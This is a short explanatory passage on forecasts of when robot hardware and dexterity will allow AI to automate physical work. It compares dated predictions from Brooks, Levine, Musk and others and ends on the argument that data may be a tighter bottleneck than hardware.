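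Few people have tried to predict the delay. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a note proposing research on the subject, says almost nobody is working out what progress in robotics implies for how fast AI will transform the economy. Most available dates are for less than full automation, and some are company plans or research goals. One comes from Tacta, a start-up whose first robots are for manufacturing, according to The Robot Report.

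| Source | What it expects or plans | Date | Assumption about hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacta | First deliveries of its robots | Early 2027 | Its own new robot is good enough for some factory work |
| Musk | Optimus deliveries to other companies | Around the end of 2027 | Tesla can make the hand durable by then |
| Read | A transformation in robot manipulation (a goal) | About 2029 | Robots need new sensors, actuators and hands |
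| Levine | Robots that run a household on their own | 2030 (median) | Cheap, imprecise arms can be enough |
| Holson | Home robots | 2032 at the earliest | Grippers can do more than he once thought, but reliability is a problem |
| Brooks | Robot dexterity still far below that of human hands | Beyond 2036 | Touch and better hands need years of research, then years of development |
| Forethought | Robot numbers double in a year to a few years | Once AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies | Today's technology can do every physical job |

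In 2025, Brooks predicted that usable robot dexterity would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". This is one of five predictions he said he would check against events until the start of 2036 (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*). He confirmed in mid-2026 that he would keep scoring them (Brooks, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). He is even more pessimistic about humanoids that can step into any manual job and do it as well as a person, and calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect them within decades.

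Levine and Brooks disagree less about robot hands than their dates suggest. A robot with two clumsy grippers might run a household in 2030 if its owner didn't mind slow work, and its hands could still be pathetic by human standards in 2036. Neither date shows how much factory work or nursing such a robot could do.

Hardware may also not be what currently holds robots back. According to *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, data seems to be the scarcest input, and the largest robot manipulation models have been trained with only about 1% of the compute used for leading AI models in other fields. Levine told Patel that today's AI doesn't push robots to their physical limits. He expects better AI to do so, which would make it much clearer how much hardware development remains.
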